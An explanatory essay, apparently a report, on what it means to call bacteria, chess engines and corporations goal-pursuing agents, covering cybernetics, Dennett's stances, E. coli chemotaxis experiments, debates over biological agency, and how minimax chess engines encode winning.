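# Do bacteria, chess engines and corporations pursue goals? What the label "agent" explains

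## What do "agent", "goal" and "alive" mean?

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. A person looking for work is an agent, and on most accounts a dog digging for a bone is one too. Biologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers also use the word for things much less like people, such as bacteria, chess engines and corporations. They disagree about whether the word describes a fact in these cases, is a convenient way of talking, or is misleading.

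The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a single cell that lives in the guts of mammals. It swims, and it tends to end up where there is more food. Biologists call this chemotaxis, the movement of a cell up or down a chemical gradient. The cell is alive but has no brain or nerves. Even so, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought the goal of a bacterium's movement was to reach an area of higher oxygen, as the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) reports in *Goal Attributions in Biology*.

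A chess engine is a computer program that receives a chess position and returns a move. It typically looks ahead through many possible continuations and compares them using an evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. The best engines beat every human player. An engine is not alive in the ordinary sense, since it does not feed or grow and is only a stored file between games.

A corporation is a legally constituted company with shareholders, directors and employees. It can own a factory, sign a lease and sue a supplier in its own name, and people routinely explain what it does by its pursuit of profit. Its members, the people who make it up and act in its name, have aims of their own, such as a promotion or a quiet life. An entry on acting together in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) describes someone who suffers several bits of rudeness from different people.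 Either each person was rude for private reasons and the timing is a coincidence, or the rudeness comes from "a unified exercise of agency". Ten decisions by ten managers could likewise be made for separate private reasons or come from the corporation acting as one agent.

Human beings have life, intelligence and a single mind all at once, so they are a poor guide to which of these the pursuit of a goal depends on. Bacteria, chess engines and corporations separate these features. A bacterium is alive but has no nervous system, a chess engine has skill but is not alive, and a corporation consists of living people who already pursue goals, so it is unclear whether the corporation itself also pursues them.

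### Two senses of "agent"

The word "agent" has always been used loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest English use recorded in the Oxford English Dictionary is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where an agent is a force capable of acting on matter. Chemists still use the word in a similar sense when they speak of a bleaching agent. Markus Schlosser's *Agency*, in the same encyclopedia, points out that agents in this broad sense are virtually everywhere, since any two things that affect each other act on each other. Philosophers usually mean a being that can act intentionally, which is far narrower and rules out bacteria before anyone has examined them. Defining an agent as something that pursues goals falls between these two senses and leaves open whether bacteria, chess engines and corporations qualify.

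Lawyers and economists also use "agent" to mean someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller or a manager does for shareholders. In this report, "agent" means only a system that pursues a goal, and "representative" means someone who acts for another.

The confusion does harm in the case of corporations. A sales director who signs a contract represents the corporation, but this doesn't show that the corporation is an agent with goals for her to serve, tempting as that inference is. An executor also represents a dead man's estate, and nobody thinks the estate has goals.

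### Goals, end states and functions

In the early 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as a system narrowing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one.

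The two men then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to say which machines have purposes. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) rejected the view that all of them do. A clock moves in an orderly way, and its maker had a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it fires just as well at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different, because signals from the target steer it, so it turns when the ship turns. In this arrangement, called negative feedback, the size of the remaining error controls what the machine does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues found the same arrangement in living things, down to single cells. On their account, an amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but it doesn't anticipate where a moving source will be, the way a cat does when it runs to cut off a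 mouse.

A system has a goal, in a workable sense of the word, if its behaviour tends to bring about a particular state and changes with circumstances in order to do so. The torpedo's goal is contact with its target. Goal-directed behaviour, the outward sign of a goal, reaches the same end from different starting points and recovers after disturbance, and it need not involve a mind.

The outward sign is not enough, however. A ball released anywhere on the side of a valley comes to rest at the bottom, and if it is pushed, it rolls back. It has an end state and passes both tests, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel based his account of goal-directedness on much the same two tests. He saw the problem in a marble rolling down the side of a bowl and added a condition to exclude it. Okasha finds that condition obscure. He thinks no account of this type has managed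 to exclude the marble while also identifying one definite goal for each process and allowing for goals that no longer exist, as when a salmon heads for a home stream that has dried up.

Rosenblueth and colleagues used a simpler test, counting behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A ball fails because it gets its energy from whatever lifted it. But a soaring bird also fails, because it gets its energy from the air, even though it may well be heading for a destination.

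A more useful test is to interfere with the internal parts. If someone cuts the wire between the torpedo's sensor and its rudder, the torpedo still runs at full speed but no longer turns when the ship does, because separate parts handle propulsion and correction. The ball has no separate part for correction, because the same slope and gravity that carry it down also bring it back. This test won't settle every borderline case, but it distinguishes the torpedo from the ball by how each one works.

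A goal also differs from a function, which is what a thing is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. Okasha remarks that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because antlers just sit there, and only something that behaves can have a goal. Something that behaves can have both a function and a goal, and the two can differ. Suppose the torpedo steers by the sound of propellers. Its function is to sink ships, but its goal, the state its steering brings about, is contact with the source of the noise. If a ship tows a noisy decoy and the torpedo hits that instead, the torpedo reaches its goal but fails in its function.

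Nature has similar cases. The philosopher Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that keep the light around them roughly constant by rising and sinking during the day. Experiments with artificial lamps can show that the plankton are following the light. Wright thought the function of this movement was to maintain a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks escape from predators is more likely. On either view, the plankton track light but benefit from something else.

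### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Much of the later argument about agents uses vocabulary that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He described three strategies that a person playing chess against a computer might use to predict its next move, and called them stances.

Taking the design stance means predicting what a system will do from what its parts are for, assuming they work. For example, someone who has a computer's program can follow its instructions by hand to work out the computer's reply. People take this stance all the time, towards plants as well as machines. Dennett's examples include expecting a match to light when struck and expecting heavy pruning to thicken a bush.

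Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, ignoring what anything is for. In principle, one could trace the electrical effects of a typed move through the computer to the printed answer, but in practice nobody could keep track of so many variables. People therefore save the physical stance for breakdowns. They use it to predict that the computer will not answer because somebody has unplugged it or the room has flooded, which they could not work out from the program alone.

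By 1971, Dennett thought, the best chess computers had become too complicated for even their designers to predict their moves from the program. An opponent could still predict a move by working out the best one in the position and expecting the machine to play it. Someone who does this is taking the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asking what it would be most reasonable for it to do, given its goals, constraints and information. In chess, the goals include checkmate and winning pieces, the constraints are the rules, and the information includes the position on the board and possibly the opponent's weaknesses, if the program has any record of them.

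Dennett called such predictions precarious. They fail if the program has a flaw, if no single move is best, or if the person predicting is a weaker player than the machine. Everyone is now a weaker player than a modern engine. Even a grandmaster often cannot predict the engine's next move, though he can be very confident that it will win.

People choose between the stances for practical reasons, and the same person may switch. In Dennett's account, the chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, the engineer who wants to improve it takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance. His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer makes its behaviour predictable, not that it really has them. Whether such success shows that the goals are real is a separate dispute.

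The stances also apply to things other than computers. Dennett imagined strange creatures on a distant planet and argued that evidence of natural selection would justify taking the intentional stance towards them, since selection tends to leave creatures that respond suitably to their surroundings. The same reasoning justifies taking that stance towards the bacterium. An investor who expects a company to close a plant because it wants to protect its profits is also taking the intentional stance, probably without noticing.

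### Four concepts of agent

People who call something an agent may mean very different things, even when they don't mean a representative. Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agency, each used in some field. Whether bacteria, chess engines and corporations count as agents depends on which concept is used.

In the minimal sense, an agent is anything that does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. The philosopher Fred Dretske gives the example of a rat's paw moving towards a lever. When the rat moves its paw, the immediate cause is inside the rat, but when an experimenter moves it, the cause is outside. A swimming bacterium is an agent in this sense, and so is a chess engine computing a move. A corporation that closes a plant is one too, provided that its directors' decisions count as internal to it. A species is not, because extinction is something that happens to it.

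Computer scientists require more of an intelligent agent, which must sense its environment and change its behaviour in response. A thermostat meets this standard, and so do all three cases. The bacterium responds to chemicals, the engine to its opponent's moves, and the corporation to prices and sales. The simplest intelligent agents respond only to their present input, while more elaborate ones learn or search ahead for a way to reach a goal. The engine searches ahead on a scale that no person can match. Where the bacterium falls in this range depends on the details of chemotaxis.

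In economics, a rational agent is one whose choices are consistent. For example, if it chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. If its choices are consistent enough, a utility function can assign each outcome a number so that the agent behaves as if it always chose the available outcome with the highest number. The theory describes only the agent's choices, not what goes on inside it. A chess engine comes close to this by design, because it ranks positions by number. Textbook economics treats a corporation as maximising profit, but a real corporation may choose inconsistently when its members disagree. It is not obvious what would count as a choice for a bacterium. Okasha's clear examples of choice all involve animals with nervous systems, such as a butterfly choosing a plant to lay its eggs on.

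The intentional concept is the most demanding. An intentional agent acts because of its own beliefs, desires and intentions. The bacterium does not qualify. Okasha assumes all parties would agree that it does not swim towards oxygen because it believes the oxygen is there and wants to reach it. The engine and the corporation are harder to classify, because the answer depends on what a belief is. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that beliefs require language and that only human beings have them. On the standard theory, as Schlosser's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, agency requires a certain functional organisation, in which mental states cause the right movements in the right way. A program or a company may meet that requirement if "functional" is read generously, but not if the mental states must be of the familiar kind.

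Okasha's concept of an intentional agent is easy to confuse with Dennett's intentional stance. Okasha's concept concerns what actually causes a thing's behaviour, whereas Dennett's stance is a method of prediction that one can use even for a thing that has no beliefs.

Some writers on organisms want a concept of agency that requires more than flexible response but doesn't require a psychology. They mean activity that is both goal-directed and self-determining, which they attribute to every organism, with or without a nervous system. The paper *Biological agency* rejects the claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain this capacity, arguing that current biology doesn't support that claim. Still, the concept responds to a real discomfort with the computer scientists' concept, which puts a bacterium and a thermostat in the same class even though the bacterium is alive,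 the most obvious difference between them.

### Marks of life

There is no agreed definition of life to apply to the three cases. An appendix to *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135 definitions, the oldest from 1855. One of the shortest reads "Life is replication plus metabolism." Biology textbooks tend to give a list of properties instead, and the lists vary with the interests of their authors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* (2003). Four properties recur, and each has awkward cases, several of which come from the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life*:

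- Metabolism: the system takes in matter and energy and turns them into its own substance and activity. Fire processes energy too.
- Self-maintenance: the system keeps itself going and makes good its losses. Parasites cannot manage this without a host.
- Reproduction: the system makes more of its kind. Mules, as a rule, do not.
- Evolution: a population of such systems changes over generations by natural selection. Prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, can evolve as well.

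Definitions that combine several marks of life have the same problem. NASA's working definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", may include viruses and exclude mules. The word "chemical" also rules out any computer program, while other definitions would leave open whether a program could be alive.

Gayon (2010) describes a standard view of life that rests on two conditions, the self-maintenance of an individual and the open-ended evolution of a collection of similar things. The conditions apply to different things, since a single bacterium maintains itself but only its lineage evolves. Anyone who asks whether a corporation is alive therefore has to say whether they mean one company or a population of companies that copy one another.

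Goals do not appear in any of the four marks, but they do in Aristotle's account of life. He held that living things have a form, a material and a goal-directedness of their own, and that their capacity to resist internal and external disturbance is the essential difference between them and everything else. If that capacity were the only test, it would be hard to exclude a homing torpedo from the living things.

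## What is a bacterium doing when it swims towards food?

An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long. It swims by rotating several thin, corkscrew-shaped filaments called flagella, each with a motor at its base. While the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella wind into a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight line, which biologists call a run. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for a fraction of a second, then sets off again in a more or less random direction. The cell can't steer towards anything, so it can affect where it ends up only by changing how soon it tumbles.

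Thomas Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces tracks of two cells from 1972. A normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres a second. A mutant incapable of chemotaxis made a single run in 7.2 seconds, at 31.3 micrometres a second. The mutant could swim but did not tumble. Similarly, a torpedo with the wire cut between its sensor and its rudder would keep moving but could not correct its course. The bacterium, like the torpedo and unlike the ball in the valley, has separate parts for moving and for correcting its movement.

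### From receptor to motor

Molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, bind to receptors, which are proteins that span the cell's membrane. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor, and the two most abundant are Tar, which binds aspartate, and Tsr, which binds another amino acid, serine. Inside the cell, the receptors are attached to CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that adds phosphate groups to other proteins). CheA passes phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which diffuses through the cell to the motors. CheY with a phosphate makes a motor more likely to turn clockwise, so the more of it there is, the more the cell tumbles. Another protein, CheZ, continually removes the phosphate from CheY, so the signal soon fades.

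When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active. CheA then phosphorylates less CheY, so the motors turn counterclockwise for longer and the run continues.

With only these parts, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble and could no longer respond to small differences in concentration. A slower process prevents this. The enzyme CheR adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the inner part of the receptors, and the tags make CheA more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags, and it works faster when CheA is active. When aspartate rises, CheA's activity drops, CheB slows down, tags accumulate, and CheA's activity returns to its earlier level. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, give about 0.05 seconds for CheA's first response and measured about 10 seconds for the recovery.

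This delay gives the cell a memory. The number of tags reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while receptor binding reflects the concentration now. CheA's activity depends on both, so it shows whether the concentration has recently risen or fallen.

### How a comparison in time moves a cell through space

A simplified example shows why this is enough to climb a gradient. Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and the attractant concentration rises to the right by 1 unit every 10 micrometres. Every half second, the cell compares the current concentration with that of half a second ago. If it is heading right, the concentration has risen, say from 100 to 101, and the cell tumbles with probability 0.4. If it is heading left, the concentration has fallen, and the cell tumbles with probability 0.5. After a tumble, it is equally likely to go either way.

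The average number of half-seconds in a run is 1 divided by the probability of tumbling. Runs to the right therefore last 2.5 half-seconds on average and cover 25 micrometres. Runs to the left last 2 half-seconds and cover 20 micrometres. One run each way takes 2.25 seconds (ignoring the time spent tumbling) and leaves the cell 5 micrometres further right. The cell drifts up the gradient at about 2.2 micrometres a second, which is 11% of its swimming speed, or about 130 micrometres a minute.

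The cell often breaks off a run in the right direction, and half the time it continues a run in the wrong direction. It still moves towards the food because a small bias adds up over many runs. If the two probabilities were equal, the cell would not drift, and if they were swapped, it would drift left at the same speed.

Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, tested whether real bacteria compare concentrations over time by removing the gradient. They worked with *Salmonella typhimurium*, a relative of *E. coli* that also runs and tumbles. They suddenly moved the bacteria from one uniform concentration of attractant to another, so that afterwards no direction was better than any other. A drop in concentration made the bacteria tumble, as they do when they swim down a gradient. A rise made them swim unusually smoothly, as if they were heading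 somewhere better. Both effects gradually wore off.

### Two experiments on what counts as success

Uri Alon, Michael Surette, Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler studied this recovery in 1999. They altered *E. coli* so that different cultures made different amounts of CheR, up to about fifty times the normal amount, and then added aspartate. The cultures differed greatly in their normal tumbling rate and in how long they took to recover, but the cells in each culture returned almost exactly to the tumbling rate they had before the aspartate. The precise recovery therefore comes from the way the feedback is arranged and doesn't depend on finely balanced amounts of protein.

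This makes the cell's goal harder to identify, because returning to the same state after a disturbance is one of the outward signs of goal-directed behaviour. By that sign, keeping a steady rate of tumbling is as good a candidate for the goal as reaching food. Two feedback loops are involved. In the one inside the cell, the methyl tags restore CheA's activity. In the larger one, which includes the cell's surroundings, swimming changes the concentration around the cell, and the concentration changes how the cell swims. Someone who says "the bacterium pursues a goal" has to say which loop they mean, though most people mean the larger one.

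In 1978 Shahid Khan, Robert Macnab and colleagues described mutants of *Salmonella* with an inverted response: attractants made them tumble, and repellents made them swim smoothly. These mutants have the swapped probabilities of the example, so their runs would tend to carry them away from food. If a goal is just a state that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, the mutant's goal is to get away from aspartate. Most people would rather say that it is trying to reach food and getting it wrong, but that requires a standard of success that does not come from the mutant's own behaviour.

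### How little information is enough

In real cells the comparison is unreliable because receptors and enzymes fluctuate at random. Mattingly and colleagues measured how much information a cell gets about its surroundings, in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A run lasts about a second, so a cell would need about 1 bit per second to always detect whether the concentration was rising before it tumbled.

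The researchers fixed 442 cells in place, raised and lowered the attractant around them by 10%, and used fluorescent labels to follow CheA's activity. They measured the random fluctuations in that activity in separate recordings, and tracked free-swimming cells to find out what changes in concentration a cell would meet. In shallow gradients, the cells acquired around 0.01 bits of information per second, about a hundredth of what they would need to make reliable decisions.

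Mattingly and colleagues also derived the fastest climb that a given amount of information allows:

v/v₀ ≤ F × √(ln 2 × I / 12D)

Here v is the average speed up the gradient, v₀ is the swimming speed during a run, and I is the information in bits per second. D measures how quickly random jostling turns a running cell off course. F depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and was about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times as much information to climb twice as fast, but even a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6% of swimming speed.

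The team then tracked swimming cells for more than 100,000 seconds in each of several gradients. Where the concentration rose by about a fifth per millimetre, their results imply that a cell gained about 0.009 bits a second and climbed at about 0.9 micrometres a second. Overall, the cells climbed at about 66% of the highest speed possible with the information they had.

So the cells make good use of their information, but they collect surprisingly little. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated how much an ideal cell could learn from the arrival of individual molecules at its receptors. *E. coli* captured about 1% of that or less in very shallow gradients, and up to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered. Noise inside the cell accounts for the loss. Following an argument by Howard Berg and Edward Purcell, biophysicists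 had believed for nearly fifty years that bacteria sense chemicals about as well as physics permits. That argument assumed that a cell has to judge its direction correctly within a single run, but the simplified example shows that it doesn't have to.

Both percentages depend on a choice of goal. The 2021 paper treats climbing the gradient as the goal of chemotaxis and rates the cells by how fast they do it. But Mattingly and colleagues note that selection may also have favoured cells that stay at a peak, or that can sense over a wide range of concentrations, even if they climb more slowly. They add that a better sensor might use more energy than it is worth. The measurements are not yet enough to distinguish these explanations.

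### Attractant, nutrient, survival or offspring

In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler published the classic evidence on what *E. coli* seeks. He put a fine glass tube containing a chemical into a suspension of bacteria, left it for about an hour, and counted the cells that had swum in. Mutants that could no longer metabolise the sugar galactose still swam to it. Normal cells swam to fucose, a similar sugar they could not use. Some good foods, such as glycerol, did not attract them. Adler concluded that being food is neither necessary nor sufficient for a chemical to attract the bacteria.

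The attractant in the 2021 experiments, methyl-aspartate, imitates a nutrient, but the cells cannot live on it. *E. coli* follows it anyway, much as a torpedo follows a noisy decoy away from a ship.

Even in nature, how strongly a compound attracts bacteria is only loosely related to how much it helps them grow, according to a review cited in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*. The amino acid leucine repels *E. coli*, for example, and oxygen can attract or repel it. The review also describes other benefits of chemotaxis, such as spreading into new territory. So it would be too simple to say that chemotaxis evolved just to bring the cell as much food as possible.

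A bacterium could work differently, with its movement depending on whether it was actually being fed. Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Ezequiel Di Paolo built a computer model of this kind in 2010. In their simulated cell, which was as simple as they could make it, the state of the metabolism itself controlled the tumbling. The model shows that such chemotaxis is possible, not that any particular species relies on it, but it suggests how to tell the two goals apart:

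- Offer the cell an imitation food. A cell that follows receptor signals will swim to it, while a cell that follows its metabolism will not.
- Block the reactions that digest a real food. The attraction should survive in the first kind of cell and disappear in the second.
- Supply plenty of some other food. The first kind of cell should still swim towards the original chemical, but the second should have little reason to.

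By all of these tests, *E. coli* is following receptor signals when it swims towards sugars like galactose. The mutants swam towards galactose even though they could not digest it, and Adler found that bacteria kept swimming towards an attractant even when surrounded by other food. The response to oxygen is different because one of the receptors involved, Aer, responds to the state of the reactions that supply the cell with energy, so the cell is partly tracking its own condition. Mayr's example of a bacterium swimming towards oxygen is therefore a better case of pursuing something the cell needs than the more familiar one of swimming towards sugar.

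The chemotaxis circuit doesn't measure the cell's chances of survival or its number of offspring, but these help explain why the circuit exists. Where chemicals are unevenly distributed, cells with chemotaxis have an advantage over cells that swim without direction, so lineages with a useful circuit tend to spread. A cell that inherits the circuit from these successful ancestors will still swim towards methyl-aspartate, which does it no good.

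The experiments therefore best support a modest goal, reaching higher concentrations of the chemicals that the bacterium's receptors respond to as attractants. Obtaining nutrients is at most a function of this behaviour, and survival and reproduction help explain it only through natural selection.

These chemicals can also give a bacterium conflicting signals, and it may pause when they do. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* proposes that an organism acts as an agent when it has to weigh several goals, rather than pursue just one, and natural selection has not already fixed the outcome. *E. coli* does a kind of weighing, because its different types of receptor sit together in clusters and influence one another. But if inherited rules determine the result, natural selection has already fixed the outcome. The result might instead depend on random differences between clusters, which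 would make the cell unusual, but it is hard to see why that should count as deliberating. The proposal needs a third possibility, and chemotaxis does not clearly provide one.

### An agent without a mind?

The philosopher Fermín Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that bacteria are agents even though they have no cognition. He thinks that people who assume agency requires cognition are forced to treat bacteria as either mere automata or thinkers. In his view they are neither, because they are too adaptive to be machines but cannot respond to reasons in the open-ended way that a thinking agent can. He takes agency to be the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that an organism's surroundings offer it. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, from bacteria up to people.

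In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda explains what citing a goal adds to an account of the mechanism. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle does, because catching it requires turning left. If the goal had required something else, the cheetah would have done that instead. An explanation that cites the goal captures this pattern, and it can also apply to an amoeba that hunts its prey with completely different machinery. Fulda sees no conflict between this kind of explanation and a causal explanation of each movement.

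Chemotaxis fits this account if the goal is more attractant. Wherever the aspartate is, the cell tends to end up nearer to it, through a different series of runs and tumbles each time. But if the goal is food, the account fails when getting food would require ignoring methyl-aspartate, because the cell still responds to it.

The evidence gives less support to Fulda's claim that bacteria are too adaptive to be machines. For small changes in concentration, Mattingly and colleagues described the average response of CheA well with a formula containing three constants, one for its strength and two for its timing. Nothing about this response seems beyond a machine. Fulda also distinguishes organisms from machines by arguing that a guided missile gets its goal from its designers, while an organism's goals are its own. But a bacterium no more controls which receptors it inherits than the missile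 controls which sensor it is given. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* similarly objects that if natural selection has shaped an organism's goal-directed behaviour, the organism is no more the cause of that behaviour than a robot lawnmower is of its own.

Fulda treats natural selection as a separate issue, but the inverted mutant makes it hard to leave out. He holds that a goal sets a standard by which behaviour can be appropriate or not. The mutant's movements look like a good way of avoiding aspartate, so calling them inappropriate requires some other standard. One could say that the mutant fails to do what its ancestors' circuit was selected for, or that it fails to get what it needs to stay alive. Both answers depend on more than the pattern of movement on which Fulda bases his account of agency.

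### "A concept without a research program"

James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, and his colleague Richard Gawne would explain the bacterium's swimming without the concept of agency. Their paper *Biological agency* calls it "a concept without a research program". They think biologists already have two good kinds of explanation and that agency doesn't provide a third. Mechanisms explain how an organism does something, and natural selection explains why what it does is usually useful.

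They also object that goals are easy to make up afterwards. Saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing does not help anyone predict when healing will fail. They argue that a goal can explain something only if it corresponds to a detectable feature of the organism other than the outcome itself. They also object to the claim that the organism "as a whole" controls its parts, because testing it would require changing the whole without changing the parts, which is impossible.

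One of their examples is also about *E. coli*, which switches on the genes it needs to digest lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is available. Some writers call this a choice. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to describe the cell as a system with two stable states, because this connects it with models that biologists can test. They point out that certain chemical mixtures also switch between states, and that nobody wants to call those agents.

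The history of chemotaxis research largely supports them. Researchers learned how chemotaxis works by disabling genes, altering the amount of one protein, or changing the chemicals surrounding the cell. None of them had to assume that the bacterium was an agent.

The objection about made-up goals is weaker here, at least if the goal is to reach more attractant. A biologist can detect receptor binding and CheA's activity before the cell gets anywhere, and can use them to predict that it will swim towards a useless imitation of an attractant. The cells in Macnab and Koshland's experiment had no destination to reach, but their behaviour still showed what they were tracking. The objection does apply to anyone who says that the cell swims "in order to survive" and offers only its survival as evidence.

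Goals have also been useful in research. Mattingly and colleagues started from a goal, calculated what an "ideal agent" could achieve with the molecules that reach it, and found that real cells fall far short. They needed a standard of success to find that shortfall. DiFrisco and Gawne can accept this, because they do not deny that bacteria behave as if they had goals, and they say that this goal-directedness is an adaptation. The calculation does not require the bacterium to be an agent in any further sense.

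The biologists they criticise deny that agency is mysterious. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Sonia Sultan says that by agency she means a physical capacity, with no conscious desire or intention behind it, and that whether organisms widely have it can be tested. DiFrisco replies in the same essay that talk of an organism's decisions is just shorthand for a mechanism. It is hard to name an observation of *E. coli* that would settle their disagreement, since they could agree about every run and tumble.

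The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, thinks DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival explanation when it is something to be explained. He points out that photosynthesis also consists of molecular events, and biologists don't conclude that the word is useless. Natural selection doesn't explain how a capacity works either. It produced eyes, but nobody could understand vision without optics and neuroscience.

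Ball is right that a mechanism doesn't make the behaviour it produces any less real. Knowing about CheA doesn't change the fact that the cell climbs the gradient. But DiFrisco and Gawne rely on natural selection and mechanism together, not on selection alone. For chemotaxis, the two already explain most of what Ball wants a theory of agency to explain, such as how the cell senses its surroundings and what keeps it moving towards a goal.

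One of Ball's examples also shows how easily people see goals that are not there. DiFrisco and Gawne had cited a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which triangles and a circle move about and viewers see one shape chasing another. Ball answers that the viewers were right to detect a purpose, but attributed it to the shapes instead of the filmmakers. He then says a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues its bacterium just as a fox pursues a hare. But a phage has no motor, so it doesn't pursue the bacterium but drifts until it bumps into one. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium would have been a much better example.

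Ball still needs a reason to think that the chasing fox and the swimming bacterium have enough in common for one theory to cover both. Photosynthesis became an established concept in biology because people found a definite set of processes behind it. Nobody has yet found such processes for agency, as an otherwise sympathetic essay in Quanta Magazine acknowledges. Ball himself observes that a hungry fox may leave a hare alone because the chase looks too risky or because the fox has young to look after. Adler's bacteria, by contrast, kept swimming towards an attractant even when they had plenty of other food.

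## What in a chess engine corresponds to wanting to win?

A conventional chess engine spends nearly all its time comparing possible continuations, whereas a bacterium can't compare two routes to food before taking one. In some engines, the part that makes them play for a win is easier to identify than the corresponding part of a bacterium, because people wrote the program. Other engines learned to play from examples, so researchers have had to interfere with their parts and watch what changes to find out what goes on inside them, as biologists did with chemotaxis.

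### How an engine chooses a move

Chess has far too many possible games for a program to play each one out. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed stopping after a few moves and estimating who stands better. His evaluation function counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the same for the opponent's pieces. It also makes small corrections, such as a tenth of a point for each legal move a player has. The king counts 200, more than everything else on the board combined. Kings are never actually captured, because the game ends one move earlier, at checkmate, so Shannon used the king's value to represent checkmate in the sum.

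The score straight after a move isn't much use, because the opponent gets to reply. Engines therefore use a rule called minimax, which assumes the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the engine. The engine scores each move by the position after that reply and plays the move with the highest score.

Suppose an engine must choose between moves A and B, and positive numbers are good for it. Move A allows two replies, worth −1 and +3, and move B allows two, worth 0 and +1. The worst outcome is −1 after A and 0 after B, so the engine plays B. It gives up the chance of +3, which would arise only if the opponent blundered. If the engine assumed that replies were random, it would choose A, which averages +1 against +0.5 for B. Minimax thus assumes that the opponent is also trying to win and sees as far ahead as the engine does, so the programmers have in effect built an intentional stance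 toward the opponent into the engine.

The engine can also skip some of this work. Suppose it examines B first and finds that B guarantees at least 0. It then turns to A and finds the reply worth −1. Whatever the other reply is worth, A can't be worth more than −1, so the engine drops A and never computes the +3. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, always leads to a move as good as the one full minimax would find, but it can be much faster. If every position has 30 legal moves, looking four half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) produces 810,000 final positions. If the engine examines the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only 1,799 of them. In the example with A and B, the engine would have had to evaluate both of A's replies if it had started with the +3, so programmers put a lot of effort into guessing a good order.

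In a program like this, the high score for checkmate and the rule of choosing the highest score together correspond to wanting to win. If one sign were changed so that the program chose the lowest score, it would use the same chess knowledge to get itself checkmated, much as the inverted mutants of *Salmonella* use a working circuit to swim away from food.

### Where three engines keep the goal

Stockfish, for years the strongest engine, descends directly from Shannon's design and relies on alpha-beta search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes its evaluation function at the time as a set of rules by human experts that scored positions in hundredths of a pawn. Newer versions use a small, very fast neural network instead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this network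 learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish, which used human rules of thumb. The goal of winning is therefore represented in two places, the rules of chess and the evaluation function. When the search reaches checkmate, the rules determine the result, and the program reports how many moves away the mate is. In all other positions, the program uses the evaluation as a substitute for winning.

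A chess engine's evaluation score stands in for winning, but it can be high in a position the engine can't win. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer chess game in which Stockfish's opponent had a lost position but managed to build a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side can't break into. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, but the game was a draw. Stockfish kept a high score without getting any closer to a win, much as *E. coli* can swim towards an attractant it can't eat.

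Even the meaning of +3 depends on who is playing. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* reports that it corresponds to a better than 99% chance of winning in play between engines. Ruoss and colleagues use a formula from the chess website Lichess that converts +3 to a win percentage of about 75%. Much of the difference is probably because people often fail to hold on to a three-pawn lead.

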